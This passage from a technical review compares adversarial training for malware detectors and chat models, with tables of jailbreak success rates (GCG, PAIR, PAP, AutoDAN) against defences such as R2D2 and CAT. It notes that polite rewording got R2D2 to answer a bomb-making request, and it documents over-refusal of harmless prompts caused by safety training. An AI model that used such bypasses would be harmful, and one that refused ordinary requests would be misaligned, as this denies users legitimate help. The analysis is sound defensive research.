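| Film reviews, synonym attack | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

The figures are the share of attacked examples that the model still classified correctly. The botnet detector reads network traffic statistics to find machines that an attacker controls remotely. The unrealistic attack was PGD, the standard gradient attack on images, and every example it made broke the rules that link the statistics, such as the relation between packets and bytes. Training on these examples still protected the detector completely against the realistic attack. Both attacks relied mainly on a single feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. The results on two other botnet datasets are less informative, since the undefended detectors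 already caught 71% and 85% of the attacked traffic.

For text, the unrealistic attack changed characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", while the realistic attacks replaced words with synonyms. The partial protection is weak evidence about unreachable points, because anyone can type "pKorly". The misspelling is unrealistic only in that a reader or a spelling checker would notice it.

The malware task is the closest to the question. The realistic attack, AIMED, alters real Windows files with a genetic algorithm and runs them in a sandbox to check that they still work. Hardening the detector on 1,500 of these files raised accuracy by 19 points. Hardening it on three kinds of unrealistic examples, all feature vectors with no corresponding program, changed accuracy by less than one point, and quadrupling their number to 6,000 made no difference. One of the three unrealistic attacks satisfied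 every constraint that Dyrmishi and colleagues had been able to write down, such as the number of imported functions matching the imports listed. It helped no more than the others, so satisfying the known constraints on the features evidently isn't enough.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing the examples the attacks produced. In the botnet and text tasks, the unrealistic attack moved an example in nearly the same direction as the realistic one and by a similar distance. In the malware task, the directions were not very similar (a cosine similarity of 0.39, where 1 means identical), and AIMED's changes were on average about 2,000 times as large. AIMED altered many features related to imported functions, which the two genetic feature-space attacks hardly touched.

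The size gap makes it hard to attribute the poor result to unreachability itself. The detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, so a tiny perturbation probably left most files on the same side of every threshold. In that case, training on the altered files would have taught the forest nothing new. PGD also computed its perturbations on a separate neural network, because a forest has no gradient. Unreachable points with larger perturbations, computed against the forest itself, might have worked better.

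### When the unreachable points stand in for real ones

Whether the training carries over to real inputs depends largely on how the network's score changes between the unreachable point and the real one. If the score is a weighted sum of features, adding 30% of a call lowers it 30% as much as adding the whole call, so an update that shrinks the feature's weight to counter the partial call also weakens the effect of the whole one. If the call matters only through a unit that switches on when the fraction added, $a$, reaches 0.5, a search limited to $a\le0.3$ never activates that unit, and the update doesn't change it. A single dominant byte count, as in the botnet data, is close to the first case, while a forest of thresholds is an example of the second.

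This also fits the pattern in Li and colleagues' results. Training with small perturbations spread over many features protected against attacks that also make small changes to many features. BCA and mimicry instead change a limited number of features completely from one value to another.

Enlarging the relaxed set until it contains the real inputs would, in principle, remove the gap. For malware, the box between 0 and 1 already contains them, and the difficulty is searching it well. For prompts, the ball around each token's embedding would have to reach the other tokens' embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues found that larger balls made models more robust but less useful, and at the far end of their range of settings the model was highly robust and had no utility.

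CAT mostly held up against GCG, at least in its developers' own tests, although the malware results alone suggest it should have failed, since a GCG suffix adds whole tokens and lies far outside the ball of perturbations used in training. A plausible reason is that a language model mixes information between tokens at every layer, so a shift in the request and a string of odd tokens after it can disturb the same later computation. A malware detector with yes/no features has fewer opportunities for this kind of overlap. CAT's weak results against PAIR on Phi-3-Mini and Mistral look more like the malware case, because a rewritten request can produce the harmful reply in a way that no small shift of the original wording can.

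A defender can check for this before a full training run. In the malware and text tasks, unrealistic examples had their full effect early, and generating four times as many added nothing. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if such examples don't help at a small scale, no budget will make them help. Three tasks are a narrow basis for that conclusion, but they support running a small trial with a few realistic attacks first.

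## Updating the model, and the harmless inputs it starts to reject

If the outer update used only the adversarial examples the search found, a detector could lower its loss by calling every file malicious, and a chat model could do so by refusing every request. To prevent this, both training schemes also include harmless examples, but of different kinds.

### Two objectives

Al-Dujaili and colleagues train on batches of 16 programs, of which the first $r$ are malicious and the rest benign. The search alters each malicious program against the current detector, and the altered row replaces the original in the batch. The detector then takes one training step on this objective:

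$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{s}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{r}\max_{\bar{x}_i\in S(x_i)}L(\theta,\bar{x}_i,1)+\sum_{i=r+1}^{s}L(\theta,x_i,0)\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the batch size, and the last argument of $L$ is the correct label, 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. Training uses the benign rows unaltered, on the assumption that nobody wants a benign program flagged as malicious. Al-Dujaili and colleagues mention one exception, an attacker who adds altered benign programs to the training data to corrupt it, and leave it to future work.

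R2D2 adds up three terms. Let $x^{*}$ be a harmful request with the suffix that GCG has found, $\hat{y}$ the harmful reply, $y$ a fixed refusal, and $u$ and $v$ an ordinary prompt and its reply:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\underbrace{-\log\big(1-f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x^{*})\big)}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y\mid x^{*})}_{\text{toward}}\;\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(v\mid u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

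Training averages each term over its own examples. The away term makes the harmful reply less likely, the toward term makes the refusal more likely, and the utility term trains the model on ordinary conversations from UltraChat.

The first two terms involve only harmful requests. A model that gives the same refusal to every prompt assigns that refusal a probability of 1 and the harmful reply a probability of 0, so both terms are zero. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, R2D2's developers found they needed the third term to stop the model from refusing everything. The malware objective needs no extra term because its second sum covers benign files. A detector that calls everything malicious has no loss on the malware but a very large one on those files.

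Benign files in the batch train the detector on the kind of input it might wrongly flag, while ordinary conversations show the language model how to chat. If few of those conversations resemble harmful requests, the model can do well on them and still refuse harmless requests that do.

The form of the away term matters too. R2D2's version hardly changes once the harmful reply is unlikely, since it drops by only 0.01 when the reply's probability falls from 1% to 0.01%. Xhonneux and colleagues tried it and found no model that was both robust and useful. They use $\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x^{*})$ instead, which drops by 4.6 for the same fall in probability. This version has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering it, and they saw it dominate training until models stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore set cut-offs below which a term has almost no influence. For most of their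 models, the cut-off is −5 for the away term, where the harmful reply has a probability of about 0.7%, and 0.5 for the toward term, where the refusal has a probability of about 61%.

### More false alarms

Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained six detectors, and the table gives each one's results on 3,800 benign and 3,800 malicious test files, all unaltered.

| Search used in training | Accuracy | Benign files flagged | Malware missed |
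|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| dFGSM | 92.0% | 9.6% | 6.4% |
| rFGSM | 91.3% | 11.8% | 5.7% |
| BGA | 92.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| BCA | 91.6% | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| Grosse and colleagues' method | 90.8% | 4.3% | 14.0% |

The accuracies are comparable, as Al-Dujaili and colleagues say, but each is an average over a test set that is half malware, so fewer misses can offset more false positives. With rFGSM, accuracy fell by 0.6 points because the false positive rate rose by 3.6 points and the miss rate fell by 2.4. That is about 137 more benign files flagged and 91 more malicious files caught.

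On an ordinary computer nearly all files are benign. Out of a million benign files, the undefended detector flags 82,000 and the rFGSM detector flags 118,000, or 36,000 more. If one file in a thousand is malicious, those million benign files are accompanied by about 1,000 malicious ones, and the rFGSM detector catches about 24 more of them than the undefended detector does. The argument for accepting the extra false alarms therefore depends on altered malware, nearly all of which the undefended detector misses. Even the undefended detector's 8.2% false alarm rate would be far too high for a product that scans every file.

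The rFGSM detector was the most robust of the six and also raised the most false alarms. BGA training added no false alarms but protected less well. Each method had one training run, and a difference of under a percentage point is fewer than 40 files, so the smaller changes in the table may be chance. The comparison would have been fairer if all six detectors had been adjusted to flag the same share of benign files, because any detector misses less malware if it flags more of everything. The rFGSM detector's lower miss rate on unaltered malware may come partly from flagging more files overall.

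### More refusals

Two tests measure the same kind of error in chat models. Harmless, a set by Xhonneux and colleagues, contains 40 harmless requests written in the style of HarmBench's harmful ones. One is "Tell me how to kill a linux process". XSTest has 250 safe prompts, many with alarming words. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), XSTest pairs these with unsafe prompts that use similar words, to see whether a model responds to intent or to keywords.

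*MIXAT* reports how many of these requests Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, answers after different kinds of training. One kind, latent training, is the hidden-layer method of Sheshadri and colleagues, used with two different utility terms.

| Training | Harmless (40) | XSTest (250) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 30% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 97.5% | 50.8% |
| Latent, cross-entropy term | 45% | 38.4% |
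| Latent, KL term | 95% | 93.2% |
| PAP-AT | 97.5% | 94.0% |
| *MIXAT*'s main method | 97.5% | 74.0% |

R2D2 answers 12 of the 40 harmless requests and 84 of the 250 XSTest prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues counted 17 of the same 40, so the figure depends somewhat on the set-up, but both counts are very low. Mazeika and colleagues made R2D2 by training the base version of Mistral 7B with Zephyr's code, so undefended Zephyr is the closest comparison available, though it isn't the model R2D2 started from.

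CAT refuses few of the 40 harmless requests but half of XSTest. The 40 requests test whether a model has started to treat a style of phrasing as harmful, which CAT mostly avoids. They are too easy to show whether it has started to refuse requests because of particular words.

Larger models have the same problem. Qwen2.5-32B answers 98.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts with no defence, but 42.0% after training with CAT and 47.2% after training with *MIXAT*'s main method. *MIXAT* presents its method as keeping utility high, which is true for exam questions but not for these prompts.

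### How the usual tests missed it

Chat software wraps each message in a chat template, a set of special markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. During chat training, the model learns to act as an assistant when the template is present. Common tests of ability, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and ARC (science questions), normally use plain text without the template. In ARC, the tester only compares the probabilities of the possible answers, so the model has no opportunity to decline.

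Attack tests use the chat template, but MMLU can be run without it. A model that refuses most requests in chat can therefore look robust in attack tests and still look useful on MMLU. In Xhonneux and colleagues' tests, R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU without the template, slightly more than the 60.3% of undefended Zephyr. With the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, CAT refused 217 and undefended Zephyr refused none. *MIXAT* reports that the template lowers R2D2's MMLU score from 56.1% to 47.8%, and undefended Zephyr's only from 56.2% to 55.6%.

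Even with the chat template, MMLU scores barely reflect a model's refusals of harmless questions. R2D2 refuses 308 MMLU questions, about 5% of the exam, but it refuses two thirds of XSTest. Xhonneux and colleagues counted 217 refusals from CAT, yet *MIXAT* reports that CAT scores 55.2% with the template, about the same as undefended Zephyr.

Mazeika and colleagues relied on MT-Bench, which does use the template and has another model grade open-ended replies on a scale up to 10. Their R2D2 model scored 6.0 and Mistral 7B Instruct 6.5, and they concluded that the training preserved general performance. But they had called Zephyr the natural comparison for R2D2. When Xhonneux and colleagues tested both, Zephyr scored 7.28 and R2D2 5.74, a gap about three times as large.

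Xhonneux and colleagues think MT-Bench missed the refusals because of how its prompts are worded. HarmBench phrases its harmful requests as commands. They found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it also answered a polite request for bomb-making instructions. Politeness does not generally get around the training, since only 12.5% of politely reworded HarmBench requests succeeded, though the judge wrongly labeled some harmful answers as safe.

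The malware experiments could not go wrong in this way, because the detector reads every file in the same form and the same test measures both false positives and missed malware.

### Why harmless inputs suffer

Al-Dujaili and colleagues suggest that altering malware can make its features resemble those of benign programs, so a detector trained on the altered files becomes more likely to flag real benign programs with similar features. Suppose a detector assigns the same probability of "malicious" to every program in some region, where the training data have 70 benign files and 5 malicious ones. The probability that gives the lowest average loss there is 5/75, or about 7%, so the detector accepts all 75. Because this probability is low, the search for alterations that evade the detector tends to move malware into the region. If it moves 80 altered malicious files there, the best probability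 becomes 85/155, or about 55%, and the detector flags all 70 benign files.

Whether training on altered malware makes a detector reject more benign files depends on how close the altered files are to benign ones. Most possible rows of 22,761 features are far from any real program, and the detector may call them benign only because it has never seen an example. Training on altered malware there should not add false positives. Al-Dujaili and colleagues counted how many distinct altered rows each search produced, but did not measure how close these were to benign rows. They list this as an open question because it probably affects false positives.

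A chat model is in much the same position. The search looks for a version of the request that the model will answer, and the model has learned to answer mostly from harmless requests. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, compared models' internal representations of prompts and found that models cannot effectively separate the harmless prompts they wrongly refuse from malicious ones.

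R2D2 fits this account less neatly, because its altered requests end in strings of odd tokens that no ordinary user would type, which makes them easy to tell from harmless requests. But they begin with a command, as "Tell me a story" does, and the model seems to have learned to refuse based on the command. A harmless request can be very different overall from the altered ones and still share the feature that the model uses to decide.

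Some of *MIXAT*'s experiments vary the share of harmful requests that are rewritten persuasively before the embedding shift. With no rewriting, Zephyr answers 45.6% of XSTest. With every request rewritten and then shifted, it answers 93.6%, about as many as with PAP-AT, which uses rewritings and no shifts. So the shifts cause little over-refusal when they start from long persuasive texts, and a lot when they start from short, blunt requests, which are more like XSTest's prompts. The evidence is weak, since three runs of *MIXAT*'s main method that differed only in their random seed scored 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% on XSTest. Leaving short requests unshifted also has a drawback, since PAP-AT lets through 17.5% of plain harmful requests, compared with 2.5% for CAT.

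### Losses meant to spare harmless requests

Since 2024 researchers have changed each part of the objective, and the cost has become smaller in some experiments without going away.

The most common change is to the utility term. R2D2 and CAT train the model to reproduce the replies in UltraChat. Sheshadri and colleagues instead penalized the KL divergence between the new model's next-token probabilities and the original model's on harmless prompts, which trains the model to keep behaving as it did before. The two latent-training rows in the table differ in this term, and XSTest compliance is 93.2% with KL and 38.4% without. But at least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of harmful requests against the KL version of Zephyr, compared with 52.5% for the other version. On Llama 3 8B, the released KL model does better than CAT on both measures. It answers 63.6% of XSTest, compared with 48.4% for CAT,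 and attacks succeed against it less often. Latent training also shifts different layers than CAT does, so the loss can't explain all of the improvement.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, also adopted the KL term, but they dropped the cut-offs on the away and toward terms because they found that this made models more robust. Xhonneux and colleagues had found the cut-offs necessary with the older utility term. Perhaps the KL penalty restrains the model enough without them, but Hu and colleagues changed the utility term and the cut-offs at the same time, so their results can't confirm this.

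CAPO, which keeps the model close to its starting point and uses no ordinary chats, also did better than CAT on harmless inputs. Xhonneux and colleagues report that on Phi-3-Mini, CAPO answered 90% of the Harmless set and refused 2 MMLU questions, while CAT answered 65% and refused 20. CAPO is very sensitive to $\beta$. Smaller values require a stronger preference for the refusal, and at the low end of the range they tested, Gemma's MMLU score fell to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

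Other proposals target the overlap or the refusal itself. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes a loss that pushes the internal representations of harmful and benign prompts apart, with a KL term on the benign ones. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) replaces the fixed refusal by training the model to respond to a jailbreak as it already responds to the plain harmful request. This probably changes the model's existing behavior less, but every jailbreak training pair starts from a harmful request, so the pairs contain no harmless requests that the model should still answer. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* adds a penalty to CAT on how unevenly the embedding matrix stretches its inputs in different directions,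 and reports a better balance of robustness and utility on six models. The supporting theorem covers robustness in a simplified model that does regression, and doesn't address refusals.

A defender can also adjust the balance after training. For malware, the defender can raise the score at which the detector calls a file malicious. Chat models allow something roughly similar when training stores its changes as a separate set of weights (LoRA), which the defender can scale up or down before adding them to the original model. *MIXAT* tried scales from 0 to 1.5. Attacks succeeded less often as the scale rose, but above 1 the model became much less useful because it refused too many harmless requests. Between 0.5 and 1, the paper's main method kept most of its robustness with little loss of usefulness.

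Results from 2026 show that adversarial training still makes language models refuse harmless inputs. WARDEN, from May, made Zephyr more robust but also much more prone to refuse harmless queries. *CHASE* (2026), published in June, trains a model against an attacker that learns by reinforcement learning, and the resulting model answers 44.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest. It answers more than 60% of those in factual categories, but refuses more than 70% of those that use figurative language, ask about the privacy of fictional characters or set a question in a game or story. *CHASE* attributes this to a rule the model learned from the attacks, and suggests that refusing unsafe requests in fictional settings may be worthwhile, which is reasonable but does not justify refusing these safe prompts.

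## Whether protection carries over to other attacks

A model that withstands the attack it trained on may still fail against a different one. For the three-feature program with the row 1,0,0, the training search might miss 1,0,1, a row in the allowed set that evades the detector, and an attacker with a better search may find it. A stronger search in training would protect the detector from that row. The attacker may also replace the program's only call with a different one and submit 0,0,1. The addition-only set excludes this row, so protecting the detector from it requires a larger allowed set.

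The evasion rate does not distinguish successful inputs that belong to the set the defender trained on from those outside it. Checking whether an input belongs to that set is simple for rows of bits and for suffixes, but often impossible for rewritten requests.

### Six detectors, five attacks

Al-Dujaili and colleagues ran five attacks against each of their six detectors. The table gives the evasion rates on the 3,800 malicious test files, so one percentage point is 38 files.

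| Search used in training | Unaltered | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| dFGSM | 6.4% | 6.4% | 21.1% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| rFGSM | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| BGA | 7.6% | 39.6% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 68.4% |
| BCA | 7.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.8% | 7.9% | 98.6% |
| Grosse and colleagues | 14.0% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 37.5% | 14.1% | 15.6% |

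The first four attacks search for additions that raise the detector's loss, while the attack by Grosse and colleagues searches for additions that raise the network's output for "benign", without using its output for "malicious". All five only add features, so they search the same allowed set.

Each detector does well against the attack it was trained on. For each of the four search methods that Al-Dujaili and colleagues wrote, modified malware evades the detector trained against that method at most 0.3 percentage points (about 11 files) more often than unmodified malware does. Someone who tested only these pairings would conclude that the training had worked in every case.

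The detector trained with dFGSM misses 6.4% of the malware altered by dFGSM but 99.2% of the malware altered by Grosse and colleagues' attack. For the detector trained with BCA, the miss rates are 7.9% against BCA and 98.6% against Grosse and colleagues' attack. All the attacks choose from the same set of allowed changes, so a detector's highest miss rate against any of them is the best available estimate of its miss rate against the whole set, though the true rate may be higher. That highest rate is 99.7% for the undefended detector, 99.5% after BCA training and 99.2% after dFGSM training, so by this measure training with those two attacks achieved almost nothing. The rate is just under 70% after training with BGA or Grosse and colleagues' method, and 35.0% after rFGSM training.

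Al-Dujaili and colleagues write that every method except rFGSM performs poorly against at least one attack. That exception is generous, because the rFGSM-trained detector misses 1,330 altered files, an evasion rate of 35.0%. That is about six times as many as it misses when the files are unaltered.

dFGSM and rFGSM, which differ only in their rounding, show how narrow the protection can be. Against three of the six detectors they do exactly equally well, probably because nearly every feature ends at 0 or 1, where the two rounding rules agree. Against the detector trained with dFGSM they get 6.4% and 21.1%. Some features must therefore end in between, and the random thresholds turn them into rows that the fixed threshold did not produce in training.

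Protection can also be one-way. Training with rFGSM protects against BCA (6.8%), but training with BCA does not protect against rFGSM (99.5%). A BCA search adds at most 50 calls, so a detector trained with BCA never faced the much larger changes that the other attacks can make.

A year later, *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) came to a similar conclusion in a separate comparison of defences. It reports that adversarial training was the only defence tested that gave significant robustness. Adversarial training helped against every attack that followed the paper's rules for the attacker, but it helped most against the attacks used in training.

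### Better searches over the same rows

The 35.0% for rFGSM training underestimated what an attacker could do with additions alone. Verwer and colleagues trained five detectors on the same kind of data and attacked them with rFGSM and the three versions of GRAMS, all of which only add features. The table gives the evasion rates.

| Search used in training | Unaltered | rFGSM | GRAMS | GRAMS, random jumps | GRAMS, benign restarts |
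|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rFGSM | 7.2% | 8.0% | 42.4% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
| BGA | 6.3% | 19.9% | 53.8% | 62.9% | 90.8% |
| GRAMS | 5.3% | 6.7% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 22.2% |
| GRAMS, random jumps | 8.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% | 9.8% | 16.0% |
| GRAMS, benign restarts | 16.3% | 16.4% | 17.4% | 17.5% | 18.2% |

The detector trained with rFGSM misses 8.0% of the malware altered by rFGSM and between 42% and 64% of the malware altered by a better search. The training could have covered every evasive row that GRAMS found, so these misses come from a weak search during training. Some of the gap may also come from shorter training, though, since Verwer and colleagues trained for 50 epochs and the 2018 detectors were trained for 150.

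The lower half of the table is the best evidence that a stronger search produces broader protection. No attack gets more than 22.2% of the malware past a detector trained with any version of GRAMS. The attacks in this half may closely resemble the searches used in training, but the detector that Verwer and colleagues entered in the malware contest, trained with random jumps, was also tested against Grosse and colleagues' attack, which has a different objective and was never used in GRAMS training. That attack got 9.7% of the malware past the detector, compared with 8.0% for unaltered files.

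The evasion rates in the last row are hard to compare with the others, because a detector that flags fewer files misses more malware whatever the attacker does. Verwer and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of malware a detector catches with the share of flagged files that are malware. If half of the test files were malware, these scores imply that the detector trained with benign restarts flagged about 4% of benign files, compared with about 9% for the one trained with rFGSM and 11% for the one trained with plain GRAMS. If it were set to flag as many benign files as the others, it would probably miss less malware in every column. Its evasion rate rises by only 1.9 points between unaltered files and the strongest attack, the smallest rise in the table.

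One contest entry shows that testing a detector against several weak attacks can still be misleading. AME-AT, a detector that combines several networks, missed 5.8% of unaltered malware. The organizers attacked it with rFGSM, BGA and Grosse and colleagues' method, using full access to its parameters, and its miss rate never rose above 6.3%. Verwer and colleagues' attack entry, prepared without seeing the detector, then got 44.3% of the malware past it. An attacker with full access could have submitted those same files, so a competent white-box test should find a miss rate at least as high as a blind test does.

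The contest also shows the opposite mistake of judging attacks by their success against an undefended model. Two other teams entered malware altered by generative networks. Their files evaded the undefended detector 94.2% and 100% of the time, but none evaded any detector trained or designed to be robust. Unaltered malware evaded those detectors between 5% and 11% of the time, so the alterations made the malware easier for them to detect. Verwer and colleagues explain that such attacks drift to rows unlike any real program, such as one with all 22,761 calls present, which any defence quickly learns to reject.

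### Chat models that trained on one kind of attack

*MIXAT* includes a similar table for Zephyr 7B. The table's three trained models differ in the allowed set used in training: suffixes for R2D2, shifted embeddings for CAT and persuasive rewritings for PAP-AT. All three were tested on the same 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 points.

| Training | Plain request | GCG | PAP | PAIR | TAP | Human jailbreaks | AutoDAN | At least one |
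|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 90.0% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 7.5% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% |
| CAT | 2.5% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 70.0% |
| PAP-AT | 17.5% | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 57.5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |

PAP, TAP and PAIR are the rewriting attacks. The human jailbreaks are prompts that people had written and passed around.

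R2D2 and PAP-AT each resist the kind of attack they were trained on but are vulnerable to the other kind. R2D2, trained on GCG suffixes, resists all of them, but 65.0% of persuasive rewritings succeed against it. PAP-AT, trained on persuasive rewritings, lets 2.5% of them through, but GCG succeeds 55.0% of the time. For each model, at least one attack succeeds on 31 of the 40 requests (77.5%).

As in the 2018 malware table, rates are low against the training attack and high against others, but the cause is different. The malware detectors failed on inputs that their training should have covered, while these two chat models failed on inputs that their training left out by design. R2D2 trained on harmful requests with 20 tokens added to the end, so even a perfect search over suffixes would never have produced a persuasive rewriting. PAP-AT's 40 strategies do not include GCG suffixes.

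No single attack succeeds against CAT as often as PAP does against R2D2. The highest success rate of any one attack on CAT is 42.5%, or 17 of 40 requests, but at least one attack succeeds on 28 of the 40. So any single attack fails on at least 11 requests that another attack breaks. A table of only average or typical rates would not show this.

One weakness of the at-least-one rate is that it rises with the number of attempts. If seven independent attacks each had a 5% chance of success on every request, at least one would succeed on about 30% of requests. *MIXAT* calls the rate a proxy for universal robustness, but the rate reflects the number of attempts as well as gaps in the training. It is a reasonable measure of the risk from an attacker who keeps trying, but it isn't comparable between papers that run different numbers of attacks.

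### How firm the chat model figures are

With only 40 requests, a rate of 77.5% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 62% to 88%, so the table isn't enough to rank R2D2, CAT and PAP-AT by their at-least-one rates. But the differences between 0% and 65% for R2D2 and between 2.5% and 55% for PAP-AT are far too large to be explained by sampling error.

Repeating the attacks also changes the results. *MIXAT* reports three runs of five attacks (PAP, TAP, PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG) against the same CAT model. At least one attack succeeded on 70% of the requests in the first run, 40% in the second and 55% in the third. The 70% in the table is the highest of the three results, which average 55%. CAT's results against AutoDAN and GCG barely changed between runs. Nearly all of the variation came from the rewriting attacks, which depend on what another language model happens to write. Because an attacker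 can also repeat an attack, the highest result is more informative than the mean for judging the worst case.

*MIXAT* repeated some of the tests on 240 requests, leaving out GCG because it would have taken six days per model on one A100. PAP's success rate against CAT stayed about the same, at 38.3%, but PAIR's fell from 42.5% to 20.8%. At least one attack succeeded on 56.2% of the requests. *MIXAT* concludes that 40 requests are a good proxy for the larger set. That is fair for ranking the three models it tested this way, which are far apart, but not for estimating individual rates.

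The low success rates of PAIR and TAP against R2D2 are the least reliable numbers in the table. *MIXAT* measured 7.5% for PAIR, but Xhonneux and colleagues had measured at least 40% against the same model. An experiment with reused prompts suggests that the attack stalled in the *MIXAT* tests. Prompts that PAIR wrote against the CAT model succeeded on R2D2 20% of the time, more often than prompts it wrote against R2D2 itself. Likewise, TAP's prompts succeeded on R2D2 25% of the time when written against undefended Zephyr and 15% when written against R2D2. These differences amount to five and four requests, so chance may play a part, but both suggest that R2D2 gives the search poor feedback.

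R2D2 did much worse on a different set of harmful requests. *MIXAT* tested 40 harmful prompts from XSTest, both plain and with PAP, TAP and PAIR. R2D2 refused every plain request. PAIR succeeded on 87.5% of them, TAP on 62.5% and PAP on 55%. At least one of the four attempts worked on 95%, the same rate as for undefended Zephyr. On the 40 HarmBench requests, R2D2's rate was 70%. The wording may explain the difference, since the XSTest prompts are mostly questions and R2D2 refuses commands more readily than questions. CAT and PAP-AT did better on the XSTest prompts than on HarmBench, with attack success rates of 35% and 15%.

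Other kinds of published defences have had the same problem. Researchers reported in 2025 that attackers who adapted their methods to each of 12 language model defences got past most of them.

### The same two methods on four models

*MIXAT* also trained three other models with CAT and PAP-AT, which helps distinguish general patterns from quirks of a single model. The table gives the success rates of GCG and PAIR.

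| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, CAT | GCG, PAP-AT | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, CAT | PAIR, PAP-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 85.0% | 5.0% | 55.0% | 97.5% | 42.5% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.5% | 7.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% | 70.0% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% | 5.0% | 67.5% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70.0% | 12.5% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 65.0% | 92.5% |

CAT's protection carried over to GCG on all four models, even though a prompt with a GCG suffix lies outside the ball that CAT trains on. Against PAIR, however, CAT made no difference on Llama 3 and little on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

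PAP-AT's training on rewritings protects against suffixes only on Zephyr. On the other three models, GCG succeeds about as often after the training as before. The protection carries over to PAIR, another rewriting attack, on the two smallest models, but it shrinks on the 14-billion-parameter model and almost disappears on the largest one. On the largest model, PAP-AT is weak even against the attack it trains on, which succeeds 35% of the time, compared with 60% before training. AutoDAN's success rate there rose from 17.5% to 55.0%, so the training seems to have made the model more vulnerable to an attack it hadn't seen. All of these are single runs on 40 requests, and 300 training steps may be too few for the largest model.

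### Altered features against altered programs

For malware, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) provide the sharpest test of two different allowed sets in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* Their detector turns a Windows program into an image and classifies it with a network first trained on photographs. Because malware changes over time, they retrain the detector each month with 500 newly labelled files. They tested it on five successive months in 2024.

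They attacked this detector in two ways. The first, the gradient attack PGD, changes every pixel by up to 2/255 or 8/255, even if no program could produce the resulting image. The second, MalGuise, edits the program itself. It replaces some function calls with jumps to a new section at the end of the file, which holds the original calls along with instructions that do nothing. A tree search selects which calls to replace using only the detector's score, and the file may grow by at most 5%.

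PGD evaded the undefended detector every time, and MalGuise evaded it 13% of the time on average. Li, Akil and Bertino then trained several versions of the detector on PGD images and others on files from MalGuise. Each kind of training worked against its own attack. PGD's evasion rate fell to 3.2% against the best PGD-trained version, and MalGuise's fell to between 3% and 5% against the versions trained on its files.

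Neither kind of training carried over to the other attack. PGD still evaded the detectors trained on MalGuise files 100% of the time at both sizes. Nearly all of the detectors trained on PGD images did as badly against MalGuise as the undefended one, or worse, when set to flag 1% or 2% of benign files. Li, Akil and Bertino conclude that robustness is a property of a model paired with a threat. They attribute the result to the shape of the changes, since PGD alters every pixel slightly and MalGuise alters a few regions a lot.

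The MalGuise-trained detectors' failure against PGD is evidence of how narrow their learned protection is. It isn't a threat in practice, because almost none of PGD's images correspond to a working program, so an attacker can't use PGD directly. The failure of PGD training against real altered files matters more for a defender. It agrees with the test by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, in which gradient-based training barely helped against an agent that edits behaviour reports.

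That half is also harder to measure. MalGuise evaded the undefended detector only 13% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement to show. When Li, Akil and Bertino checked their copy of the attack against an older detector, it succeeded more than 90% of the time. To compare all nine models fairly, they also attacked only the files that every model had detected. This left between 54 and 541 files, depending on the month and the threshold, and 13% of the smallest set is seven files.

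In one of their experiments, the attack at test time differed from the one used in training only in allowing larger changes and running for more steps. Detectors trained on PGD changes of up to 2/255 faced PGD changes of up to 8/255. At the threshold that flags 2% of benign files, the larger attack evaded the weakest of these detectors every time and the strongest 70% of the time on average. The corresponding detector trained at 8/255 let through 9% of the attacks.

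### Partial transfer between program-level attacks

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, report better news from detectors that read a program's bytes directly. They worked with three attacks that change the file and keep the program working:

- In-place replacement swaps instructions for equivalent ones.
- Displacement moves pieces of code elsewhere in the file, links them with jumps and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect.
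- The Kreuk attack, named after the researcher who proposed it, appends bytes to the end of the file.

All three attacks use the detector's gradient to choose changes. The researchers trained on shortened versions of the attacks, with 1 to 10 passes over the code for the first two, and tested with up to 200.

Training a detector on an attack reduced that attack's success rate from 90% to 5% in the best case for displacement, from 26% to 6% for in-place replacement, and from 84% to 30% for the Kreuk attack. It also gave some protection against attacks the detector had not trained on, reducing their success rates by up to 65%.

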